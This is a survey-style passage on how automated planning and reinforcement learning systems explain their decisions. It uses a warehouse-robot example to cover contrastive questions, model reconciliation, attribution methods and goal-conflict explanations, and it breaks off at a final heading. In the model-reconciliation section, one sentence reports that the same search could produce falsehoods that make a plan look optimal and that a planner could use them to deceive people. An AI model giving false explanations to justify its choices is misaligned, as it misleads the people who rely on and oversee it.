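# Explaining Planned and Learned Behaviour: How Automated Planning, Reinforcement Learning, Multi-Agent Systems and Argumentation Explain Decisions, and Why Their Work Stays Separate

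## What planning and reinforcement learning do, and what there is to explain

Sequential decision making means choosing a series of actions in pursuit of a goal or reward, where earlier choices affect later ones. A delivery robot does this when it picks a route, and so does a program that plays Go or rebooks airline passengers. Several fields of artificial intelligence build such systems. Automated planning computes a course of action from a written description of the task, while reinforcement learning learns one through trial and error. Two neighbouring fields, multi-agent systems and logic-based argumentation, deal with decisions that involve other agents or conflicting reasons. People who depend on these systems often want to know why they acted as they did, and each field has developed its own way of answering.

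### A planning task

Classical planning is the simplest form of planning, in which the start state is known and the result of every action is certain. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition. A task has a finite set of facts, and a state is the set of facts that hold at one time. The task also has a start state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen) and effects (facts it makes true or false). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan has the lowest possible cost. The task model is the whole description of states, actions, costs and goals.

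Suppose a warehouse robot must carry a parcel to a shelf. It starts with the parcel in hand and its arm unfolded, and it has three actions.

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long corridor | none | robot at the shelf | 6 |
| Fold the arm | arm unfolded | arm folded | 3 |
| Take the short corridor | arm folded | robot at the shelf | 4 |

The robot has two plans worth considering. The long corridor takes 6 minutes, while folding the arm and then using the short corridor takes 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, so the robot chooses the long corridor.

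A user watches the robot do this. She knows how long folding takes, but not that the short corridor requires it. Her version of the task lacks that precondition, so she thinks the short corridor takes 4 minutes and the robot has just wasted 2. She asks why it did not take the short corridor.

Chakraborti and colleagues give a similar example with a real robot, the Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, then tuck its arm for no apparent reason before setting off. Here too, the disagreement comes from a precondition the observer doesn't know about.

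### A Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the rewards for those transitions, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each discounted by how far off it is. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

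The warehouse task fits this form if each minute earns a reward of −1, nothing is discounted (γ = 1) and every transition is certain. With the arm unfolded, taking the long corridor has an action value of −6. Folding has a value of −3 − 4 = −7, because the best next action is to take the short corridor. With the arm already folded, the short corridor has a value of −4 and the long one −6. The best policy is therefore to take the long corridor when the arm is unfolded and the short one when it is folded. The arm is never folded on this trip, but the policy still covers that case. This is the main difference between a policy, which gives an action for every state, and a plan, which is a sequence of actions from one starting state.

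A learner does not need anyone to hand it these numbers. In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action and corrects it after every step. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where α is the learning rate, r the reward just received, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose α is one half and all estimates start at zero. The first time the robot folds its arm it receives −3 and lands in a state whose best estimate is still 0, so its estimate for folding becomes −1.5. With more experience the estimate for the short corridor settles at −4, and the one for folding settles at −7.

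The learner can act on the estimate of −7, but that number is a poor basis for an explanation. It doesn't separate the 3 minutes of folding from the 4 minutes of driving. The rule that the short corridor needs a folded arm is written out in a planner's model but not in the learner's table of estimates. Explanation is even harder for large problems, where the learner replaces the table with a neural network.

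The border between planning and reinforcement learning is not sharp. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, count as planning any method that derives decisions from a model of the task, including methods that solve MDPs. In their account, reinforcement learning differs in that it learns from experience, in the environment or in a simulator.

### Multi-agent systems and argumentation

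Multi-agent systems research studies agents that act in the same environment and must account for each other's actions. Some are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which their programmers give explicit beliefs, goals and adopted plans.

Argumentation studies which claims to accept when the arguments for them conflict, given a record of which argument attacks which. An explanation in this field, as in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021), gives the reasons an argument is accepted or not.

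### What the user is asking

The user asked why the robot took the long corridor rather than the other route, not for everything that led it there. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and found that people's why-questions are typically contrastive, meaning they have the form "why P rather than Q?" Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P, which happened, the fact, and Q, which the person had in mind instead, the foil.

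People often leave the foil out. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. They may have expected her to leave it closed or open the window instead, or expected Michael to open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil was leaving the door closed, but useless if it was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

An answer can be short once the foil is known. Lipton argued that a contrastive question is generally easier to answer than a request for all the causes, since only the differences between fact and foil matter. For the robot, the differences are that the short corridor requires a folded arm and that folding takes 3 minutes. The answer should leave out the fact that both corridors lead to the shelf, which is necessary but doesn't distinguish them.

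A foil is also different from a counterfactual, although writers sometimes use the words interchangeably. The foil is another outcome, in this case the robot taking the short corridor. In Miller's usage, a counterfactual removes a cause, as in "if the arm had not been unfolded at the start, the robot would have taken the short corridor".

The share of why-questions that are contrastive is open to dispute. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every why-question has a hidden foil, because people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct evidence for planning. The researchers showed 15 people plans from three tasks and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classed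 151, about 90% of the 168, as contrastive questions about particular decisions in the plan.

That figure is probably too high. The largest group, with 75 questions, has the form "why is action A used, rather than not being used?". Lipton held that a foil of this sort ("rather than not-P") narrows nothing down, and that answering such a question amounts to listing all the causes. So about half of the contrastive questions have a foil that does little to narrow the explanation. The warehouse question is closer to a group of 35 questions that contrast one action with a specific alternative.

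### What there is to ask about

A why-question can also be about different things. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a 2020 survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, separates explanations of the planning algorithm, the task model and the plan. Saulières sorts work on reinforcement learning by whether it explains a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. If plans and other sequences count as one, the two classifications together give five possible objects of explanation.

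| Object | A question about the robot |
|---|---|
| An action | Why did it turn into the long corridor just now? |
| A plan | Why this route rather than folding the arm and taking the short one? |
| A policy | When does it ever use the short corridor? |
| The algorithm | How did it search for a route, or learn one? |
| The task model | What does the short corridor require? |

A good answer may concern something other than what the question is about. The user asks about a route, but the fact she lacks is in the task model. Explaining the search algorithm would not help her, though it might be exactly what an engineer looking for a bug needs.

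### Why explaining one prediction does not answer her

The best-known methods in explainable AI were developed for a different setting, where a system takes one input and returns one output, such as a label for a picture. Two standard tools, SHAP and LIME, are feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input influenced the output. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, treating the input features as players in a game. It credits each feature with the average change in the output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features.

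A policy also turns an input (the state) into an output (the action), so the method applies to it directly. Suppose the robot's policy takes two features as input, arm position and battery level, and half of all trips begin with the arm folded. With both features unknown, the chance that the robot takes the long corridor is 0.5. Learning that the arm is unfolded raises this chance to 1, and learning the battery level does not change it. The arm position therefore gets a score of 0.5 and the battery level gets 0.

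These scores are correct and identify the right part of the robot, but the user could fairly reply that the robot should have folded its arm. She still doesn't know that the short corridor requires folding, or that folding and driving would have taken 7 minutes in total. The scores describe only the robot's choice, and she needs to know what would have happened further along the route she had in mind. Baier and colleagues make the general point that attribution may reveal which features influenced the choice of an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

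Beechey and colleagues offer a partial reply. They distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes (the rewards it actually collects) and from its predictions of those outcomes. They show that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes, and they extend the method to do so. The calculation then includes future rewards, but it still assigns credit to features of what the agent observes, and an order of actions such as "fold first, then drive" is not one of those features. Researchers also still use attribution to explain policies. *ReShap* (2026) does so on the grounds that a policy's output depends on many state features jointly.

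Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tried to test the limitation by experiment. They first applied attribution to a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT. The ranking of influential words stayed fairly stable when they perturbed the data, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple classifier and 0.61 for a neural network. Then they turned to a language-model agent working through 50 airline customer-service tasks, where it had to search for, change and cancel bookings. A second language model read the log of each run and marked six kinds of fault. The most telling was losing track of the state of the task. Of the 16 runs with that fault, 6 succeeded, against 25 of the 34 runs without it. (Those fractions imply 31 successes in all. Elsewhere the paper reports 28, and it does not explain the gap.)

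The researchers trained a small model to predict success from the six marks and ran SHAP on it. This produced a sensible ranking of which faults mattered overall, but didn't show where any particular run had gone wrong. The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because six yes-or-no marks per run contain no information about the order of events, so no method could have recovered the moment of failure from them. The experiment does illustrate how much information is lost when a sequence is reduced to a single prediction.

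### From expert systems to classifiers

Work on explanation in AI predates the work on explaining classifiers. Expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules taken from human specialists, could show the chain of rules behind a conclusion, and their builders long regarded the ability to justify advice as essential. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that these traces fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not an explanation. In planning, Kambhampati and Hendler were using "validation structures" by 1992 to justify the role of each action in a plan. According to Miller, interest in explanation then slowed until the recent revival.

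Much of that revival goes back to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In August 2016 its programme manager presented the plan to prospective bidders. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) lists the questions he wanted systems to answer, beginning with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", the second of which is contrastive. The programme started in May 2017 with two challenges, one on classifying items in large collections of data and one on reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles. Of the 11 teams building systems, eight worked on the first challenge and six on the second, with three doing both. Later accounts that describe the programme as centred on classifiers are therefore only partly fair.

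The programme was about machine learning, and the 2016 briefing mentions planning only as one of the additional modules that an explanation "may cover". The early advances that Baier and colleagues credit with shaping the field mostly concerned neural-network classifiers. Meanwhile, researchers on planning and on multi-agent systems set up explanation workshops at their own conferences. They developed their methods largely in isolation, according to *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2025), the report of a 2024 seminar that brought several of these communities together.

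## Planning: explanation as correcting the user's model of the task

A planner can use its task model to show that a plan works and is optimal. In 2017 Chakraborti and colleagues called this kind of explanation a "soliloquy" and argued that it is of little use to most people who want an explanation. It suits an expert who is debugging the planner and knows its task model well. Everyone else judges the plan by their own understanding of the task, which a proof based only on the planner's model does not change.

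The warehouse user shows the problem. If the robot assures her that 6 minutes is the lowest possible cost, she will think it has made a mistake, because in her version of the task the short corridor takes 4. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed that the robot should find the beliefs that make its plan look wrong and correct them, which they called model reconciliation. (The robot could also avoid the question by choosing a plan that already looks sensible to her, which planning researchers call an explicable plan, but that plan may cost more or be impossible.)

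### The model reconciliation problem

Let R be the robot's task model and U the user's. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π fails in M, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of R, U and a plan π* that is optimal in R, so C(π*, R) = C*(R). The user has reason to ask for an explanation when π* isn't optimal in her model, so C(π*, U) > C*(U). In the warehouse example, the plan that uses the long corridor costs 6 in her model and the best plan costs 4, a gap of 2. An explanation is a set of corrections to U that narrows this gap, and a complete explanation reduces it to zero.

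U is the user's model of the robot's task, not of how she would do the job herself. She can walk down the short corridor without folding anything, so watching her deliver parcels would not show what she thinks the robot has to do.

Chakraborti and colleagues turn each task model into a set of features so that corrections can be counted. Each model has one feature for every fact in the start state or goal, and one for every precondition, effect and cost of each action. The robot's model includes the feature "the short corridor has the precondition arm-folded", and the user's does not. Each edit adds or removes one feature and must bring U closer to R, so every correction is true as far as the robot knows. Without that restriction, the same search could also produce falsehoods that make the plan look optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner could use them to deceive people.

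Now suppose the user has a second false belief. She thinks the robot needs 20 minutes to recharge its battery, when it really needs 30. The robot doesn't have to recharge on this trip, so the error has no bearing on her question. Her model now differs from the robot's in two places. (Strictly, correcting a cost takes two edits in this encoding, one to remove the old number and one to add the new. The counts below treat it as one.)

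### Searching for the smallest correction

Chakraborti and colleagues find the shortest complete explanation with A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the most promising candidate so far. Here, each candidate is an entire task model. The search starts from U and checks whether the robot's plan is optimal in that model, which requires solving a planning problem. If the plan isn't optimal, the algorithm generates every model that is one edit closer to R and repeats the check on those. All edits have equal weight by default, so the first model to pass is one that takes the fewest edits to reach. A designer who thinks some corrections matter more than others can weight them differently.

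In the warehouse, the plan fails the first check because the user's best plan takes 4 minutes. Correcting the charging time changes nothing. Adding the folded-arm requirement rules out driving straight down the short corridor, so the best alternative is to fold the arm first, which takes 7 minutes in total. The long corridor takes 6 minutes, so it is now optimal and the search stops.

The algorithm saves time by first trying edits that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the user would currently expect. Recharging is in neither, so the algorithm postpones that edit. But the expected plan can change during the search. If the user also thought that folding takes only 1 minute, after the first correction she would expect the robot to fold its arm and take the short corridor, for a total of 5 minutes. Folding would then be part of the expected plan, and the search would go on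 to correct its duration.

### Four requirements and four types of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements for an explanation:

- **Completeness:** the plan is optimal in the corrected model, so the user cannot think of a better one.
- **Conciseness:** the explanation contains few edits.
- **Monotonicity:** the plan stays optimal whatever else the user later learns about the robot's model.
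- **Computability:** the planner can produce the explanation in reasonable time.

These requirements often conflict, and the researchers define four types of explanation that balance them differently.

| Type | Contents | In the warehouse | Plan now optimal for the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | every difference concerning actions in the plan | nothing | no |
| Model patch | every difference between the two models | short corridor requires a folded arm; charging takes 30 minutes | yes |
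| Minimally complete | the fewest edits that make the plan optimal | short corridor requires a folded arm | yes |
| Minimally monotonic | the fewest edits that make the plan optimal and keep it so | short corridor requires a folded arm | yes |

The plan patch is empty because the robot's plan has only one action, taking the long corridor, and the user understands that action. She is mistaken about the action the robot rejected. Plan patches probably fail to answer many "why not?" questions for the same reason.

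The last two types coincide here, but they differ for the Fetch robot, which lowers its torso in the same action that tucks in its arm. Suppose the user doesn't know that moving requires either, and thinks that tucking the arm leaves the torso where it was. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. The plan then makes sense to her, but if she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate action to lower it, and the plan will look wrong again. The minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by telling her that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. These two edits don't include the one in the minimally complete explanation. Avoiding such reversals is a reason to use the longer explanation when a robot will explain many plans to the same person.

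The algorithm finds a minimally monotonic explanation by starting from R and working towards U. It looks for the largest set of differences that the robot could leave uncorrected without ever making the plan look bad. The explanation consists of the remaining differences.

A minimal explanation is much shorter than a full list of model differences in some tasks, but not in others. Chakraborti and colleagues took three standard planning problems and created user models by deleting preconditions and effects at random. In four planetary rover tasks with ten differences each, the minimally complete explanation needed only one or two edits. The plan patch contained nine or ten edits and was still incomplete. In four parcel-delivery tasks with five differences each, the minimal explanation needed four or five edits, so it was barely shorter than the full list.

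### How hard it is to compute

The search slows down quickly as the models differ more. In one block-stacking task, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Minimally monotonic explanations usually took longer to find than minimally complete ones. For each rover task, they took more than half an hour, compared with less than two minutes for minimally complete explanations.

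Most of the computation goes into checking that no better plan exists, so Chakraborti and colleagues tried a faster test. It checks whether the plan works in the corrected model, whether its cost has fallen or the user's expected plan now fails, and whether every action provides something a later step needs. The resulting explanations were usually as long as the exact ones, but in two of the parcel tasks the method returned three edits where a complete explanation needed five. An explanation can also be incomplete in the warehouse example. If the user thinks folding takes 1 minute, the faster test accepts an explanation that gives only the folded-arm requirement, and a 5-minute route still looks better to her.

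Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, analysed the problem's worst-case difficulty. An explanation always exists, because the robot can list every difference between the models in time proportional to their size. Finding a short explanation is harder. They proved that, when all actions have equal cost, deciding whether an explanation with exactly k edits exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

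Σ₂ᵖ is a complexity class one level above NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For a problem in Σ₂ᵖ, checking a solution means ruling out every possible challenge to it, though each challenge is quick to check. Here a solution is a set of k edits, and the challenges are all the plans shorter than the robot's. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class.

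Theorists believe that deciding whether a task has any plan at all, which is PSPACE-complete, is harder than finding the shortest explanation of a plan. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this comparison is not quite fair, because an explainer already has a plan, and its length limits how many alternatives there are to rule out. Finding a plan within such a length limit is NP-complete. So finding the shortest explanation of a plan is harder than finding a plan of that length, unless complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same.

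Newer algorithms have not clearly outperformed the original search. In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020) wrote both models as logical formulas and used a method based on hitting sets, which share at least one member with each of several other sets. Sreedharan and colleagues object that this solves a slightly different problem, because it only partly allows for removing false beliefs. In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) call the existing methods "woefully inadequate" and turn the task into a contest between two planners. The leader chooses the edits to the user's model and carries out the robot's plan. The follower wins if the plan fails or if the follower can find a shorter one. If the follower cannot win, the edits are a valid explanation.

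Sreedharan and Bercher compared the methods on 100 problems with five differences each and a 30-minute limit. The contest method and a plain search without heuristics both solved all 100, while the hitting-set method solved 70. The problems came from 20 original planning tasks, and the contest method and the plain search were each faster on 10 of them. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute the plain search's strong results to the short explanations, which averaged between 1 and 3.6 edits per task. Computing time may therefore not be the main obstacle when a user has only a few wrong beliefs.

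### Tests with people

In 2018 Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether people give and understand explanations of this kind. They used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building sends its plans to a commander outside. The commander has a map from before the disaster, so the two disagree about which paths rubble has blocked.

In the first part, participants took the robot's role and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's out-of-date map. Twelve participants had only to make sure that the teammate would see the route as correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference, which amounts to a model patch. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce minimal explanations when asked, but the first group mostly didn't do so unprompted.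 The researchers suggest that this was because the maps had so few differences that marking them all was easy.

Participants in both groups were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, some of which compared the route's cost with that of specific alternatives. For the warehouse user, such a note would compare the 7 minutes it takes to fold and drive with the 6 minutes for the long corridor. A minimally complete explanation leaves her to work this out herself, because the method assumes that people plan as well as the planner does. Some participants also left out facts that an observer could work out by watching. For example, someone who sees the robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear.

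In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one, and 5 points were deducted when they asked for an explanation. Those who asked about an optimal route received a plan patch, a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random. The great majority of those who asked for an explanation then answered correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

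These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The accuracy figures cover only people who had asked for an explanation, so they don't show how many would have answered correctly without one. For the model patches and the minimally complete explanations, the correct answer was always "optimal", so anyone who simply trusted the robot would have done well. The plan patches provide stronger evidence, because on some maps they showed only that the route would work, and participants mostly recognised that it might not be the best.

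The study also did not test the original plan patch. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) mention in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the version shown to participants additionally took account of one plan the user might have expected. In the warehouse example, such a patch would cover the short corridor and wouldn't be empty.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. A method that only corrects beliefs cannot help someone whose beliefs are right but who cannot see which route is shortest.

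### When the robot does not know the user's model

In the experiment, the researchers knew exactly what the commander believed because they had drawn the commander's map. A real robot rarely knows its user's beliefs this well, which is the main objection to model reconciliation. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn the user's model, but assumed for their purposes that it already had a complete one, written in the same planning language as its own. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) still relies on at least an approximation of the user's model.

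If the robot is wrong about what the user believes, the explanation may fail. Suppose the user thinks folding the arm takes 1 minute, but the robot assumes she knows it takes 3. It will tell her only that the short corridor requires a folded arm, and she will still think that folding it and taking the short corridor would have saved a minute.

One reply is to plan for several possible users at once. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a user model in which some preconditions and effects are marked as uncertain. With k uncertain items there are 2ᵏ possible users, and the robot looks for one explanation that works for all of them. It can do this by checking only two versions of the user's model. The most permissive version includes every uncertain effect that helps and none of the uncertain obstacles, and the strictest version is the reverse. If the plan is optimal in the permissive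 version and can be carried out in the strict one, it is optimal in every version in between. This works because any rival plan that succeeds in one of those versions also succeeds in the permissive one.

The drawback is that the robot may tell people things they already know. If it isn't sure whether the user knows about the folded arm, it has to mention the arm. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask first ("Do you know that the short corridor requires a folded arm?") and explain only if the answer is no. They give a method for choosing questions that keep the exchange short.

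The user's suggestions also reveal what she believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses them for tasks that combine discrete choices with continuous motion and that the user wrongly thinks are solvable. She proposes a plan, the system points to the first place where it fails, and she corrects her model and tries again until she has no plans left. The system checks each plan against its own model, so in principle it doesn't need to know in advance what else she believes. In the warehouse, the user might first propose the short corridor and be told that the arm must be folded, then propose folding it first and be told that this takes 7 minutes. This could correct her belief about folding time without the robot having to guess it, but the conversation would be longer.

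The robot can also work from a rough guess about what the user knows. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an approach that treats the user's model as a simplified copy of the robot's with some facts missing. When she proposes an alternative that wouldn't work, the robot explains why using as few of the missing facts as possible. In another approach, first developed for MDPs, the system learns from other people's feedback to predict which steps of a plan will puzzle someone who has heard a given set of facts. It then looks for the set of facts that takes the least effort to convey and leaves no step puzzling. This depends on the new user thinking like the people who provided the feedback.

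Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do not use a formal user model. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?", a language model identifies the object and the action and compares them with the robot's records. It checks in order whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether the action is in fact possible, whether the robot has located the object in the room, and whether a precondition is missing. The explanation comes from the first check that accounts for the user's question.

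The user can also correct the robot. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system updates its records. The original definition doesn't allow this, because it assumes the robot's model is correct and every edit moves the user's model towards it. That assumption is often wrong for a robot that recognises objects by camera.

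Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained failures to locate an object every time, and missing preconditions 79% of the time. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. A short dictionary of such terms raised the rate for missing preconditions to 92%. The same language model did considerably worse when given only the camera image. It was a small model running on a local computer, so the error rates are weak evidence of what larger models could achieve.

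If the warehouse user asked such a robot why it couldn't take the short corridor, it would reply that its arm was not folded. This is the minimally complete explanation, and the system finds it without modelling what she believes. The robot would not tell her that folding first takes 7 minutes, because the system explains why an action is unavailable, not why one plan is better than another. Besch and colleagues leave explanations of plan optimality to future work, along with a study of whether users find the system helpful.

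## Planning: explanation by comparison with plans that were not chosen

Through model reconciliation, the warehouse user learns that the short corridor requires a folded arm, but she still has to work out how good a plan using that corridor would have been. Alternatively, she can name the option she had in mind, and the planner can compute a plan that includes it for her to compare with the original. This approach doesn't require a model of her beliefs, so it avoids the main practical difficulty with model reconciliation.

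### Causal links

An older kind of explanation uses only the plan the robot chose. A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact, or to the goal. To explain why an action is in the plan, the planner follows the links from that action to the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues count this among the best-known methods for doing so. A 2014 system used it to help people assemble a home theatre.

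Suppose the long corridor were closed. The robot would fold its arm and take the short corridor, and someone might ask why it folded its arm. A good answer is that folding makes "arm folded" true, which the short corridor requires, and driving down that corridor gets the robot to the shelf, its goal. This answer includes the precondition the warehouse user doesn't know about.

But the robot's actual plan has only one action, and its chain of links amounts to "taking the long corridor gets the robot to the shelf". The user already knows this, and it is just as true of the short corridor. Causal links show that an action contributes to the goal, but not that another action would have had a higher cost.

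### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues, who collected the 168 user questions described earlier, built a system that answers the contrastive ones by planning again. It works in five steps:

1. The user picks a type of question and fills in the action she means.
2. The system turns her alternative into a constraint and writes it into a copy of the task model.
3. The original planner solves the restricted task.
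4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with the differences and costs highlighted, and can ask another question about either plan.

The planner needs no changes, because the system writes the constraint in the same language as the rest of the task. To require an action, the system adds a fact, such as "has taken the short corridor", makes it an effect of the action, and includes it in the goal. To forbid an action, the system adds a fact that is true at the start, that the action makes false, and that must still be true at the end. Other constraints reverse the order of two actions or confine an action to a time window.

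In the warehouse, the user asks why the plan doesn't use the short corridor. With using that corridor as an extra goal, the fastest plan has the robot fold its arm first and takes 7 minutes. The user sees this next to the robot's original plan, which takes 6 minutes.

She could instead ask why the robot took the long corridor at that moment rather than the short one. For this type of question, the system keeps the original plan up to the disputed action, replaces that action with the user's, and plans onwards from there. This fails in the warehouse because the robot can't enter the short corridor with its arm unfolded.

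Comparison is especially useful when an action looks pointless. In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two robots called Tom and Jerry store two pallets. Tom prepares the shelves and then drives to another shelf for no obvious reason. When the planner has to leave out that last move, the job takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20, because Tom is standing where Jerry needs to deliver the second pallet, so Tom has to deliver it instead.

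### Whether the comparison is fair

The robot's plan will look better than it should if the planner compares it with a poor plan that follows the user's suggestion. In the small warehouse task, the planner can find the best plan that follows the suggestion. Krarup and colleagues also deal with problems that involve durations and numerical quantities. Finding an optimal plan for these problems is undecidable in general, so their planner returns the best plan it has found when time runs out.

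The planner can also satisfy a request without making real use of the suggested action. When the user asked why Tom had not prepared shelf 4, the new plan had Tom prepare the shelf and then carry on as before, which wasted about 3 minutes. Krarup and colleagues then wrote a stricter constraint, which requires the causal links from the suggested action to reach a goal. Under this constraint, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picked it up again, and the job took 29 minutes. The shelf now formally contributed to a goal, but the user would have learned little about whether preparing it was a good idea. They leave a full solution to future work.

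Speed is less of a problem. In a test of 840 randomly generated questions about 12 standard planning tasks, the planner failed to answer 86 within the time limit of 3 or 6 minutes. On every task, the median question added less than 4 seconds to the original planning time. In a second test, the planner could still solve 20 of 30 tasks after 12 constraints were added in a row.

On some of the harder tasks, the restricted plan was better than the original. In one case, adding the restriction from a random question shortened the plan from 256 time units to about 171. In such cases, the true answer to "why not B?" is that B would have been better. That answer undermines the plan the system is supposed to justify, but it helps anyone deciding whether to follow it.

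Krarup and colleagues also tested the system on 20 people. Ten saw plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw the same kind of plans without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The researchers report a p-value of about one in ten million, but a t-test on 20 people with their t-value (5.57) would give a larger one. They seem to have counted every answer as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence. Both groups saw the alternative plans, so the study doesn't show how much the alternatives helped. Some participants wanted more than a list of differences, and one asked for "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

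### Goal conflicts

Often a planner can't achieve everything the user wants because time, fuel or money is limited. Planning researchers call this oversubscription planning. Comparing two plans is less informative in this case, because if the alternative plan misses one of the user's other goals, she can't tell whether every such plan has to miss it or only this one does.

In 2020, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues proposed answering the question "why not these goals?" by listing the other goals that achieving them would rule out (*A new approach to plan-space explanation*). This answer covers every plan that achieves what the user asked for, as Eifler, Brandao and colleagues point out in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. A comparison shows only one such plan.

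*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) bases its explanations on two kinds of set. Let G be the set of all goals the user wants to achieve.

- A **minimal unsolvable subset** is a set of goals from G that no plan can achieve together, although the planner could achieve the rest if the user dropped any one of them.
- A **minimal correction set** is a set of goals that the user can drop from G to make the rest achievable, where putting any one of them back would make the task unsolvable again.

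Their example is a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match are both in the evening, so the parent can't do both, but shopping fits with either. The only minimal unsolvable subset is {cooking, match}. The set of all three goals is also unsolvable, but it isn't minimal because cooking and the match clash even without shopping. The two minimal correction sets are {cooking} and {match}.

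The minimal correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsolvable subsets, meaning that each correction includes at least one goal from every conflict and no unnecessary goals. This holds because every unsolvable set of goals contains a minimal one, so removing at least one goal from every conflict makes the task solvable. If the shop's opening hours also clashed with the match, the conflicts would be {cooking, match} and {shopping, match}. The minimal corrections would be {match}, which resolves both conflicts, and {cooking, shopping}, which a parent who insisted on the match would have to drop.

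The method answers "why" questions with conflicts and "how" questions with corrections. If the current plan includes shopping and the match, the answer to "Why can't I cook?" is that cooking conflicts with the match, and the answer to "How could I cook?" is to give up the match. The method doesn't explain why the two goals conflict (both take place in the evening).

Goals can also describe how the robot does its job. Suppose the warehouse user would like the robot to use the short corridor, arrive within 6 minutes and never fold its arm. The short corridor conflicts with each of the other two wishes, which are compatible with each other. So the answer to "Why not use the short corridor?" would be that the robot would take more than 6 minutes to arrive and have to fold its arm. This answer gives the user both facts she needs, but only if someone listed folding as something to avoid.

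### Whether conflict explanations help people

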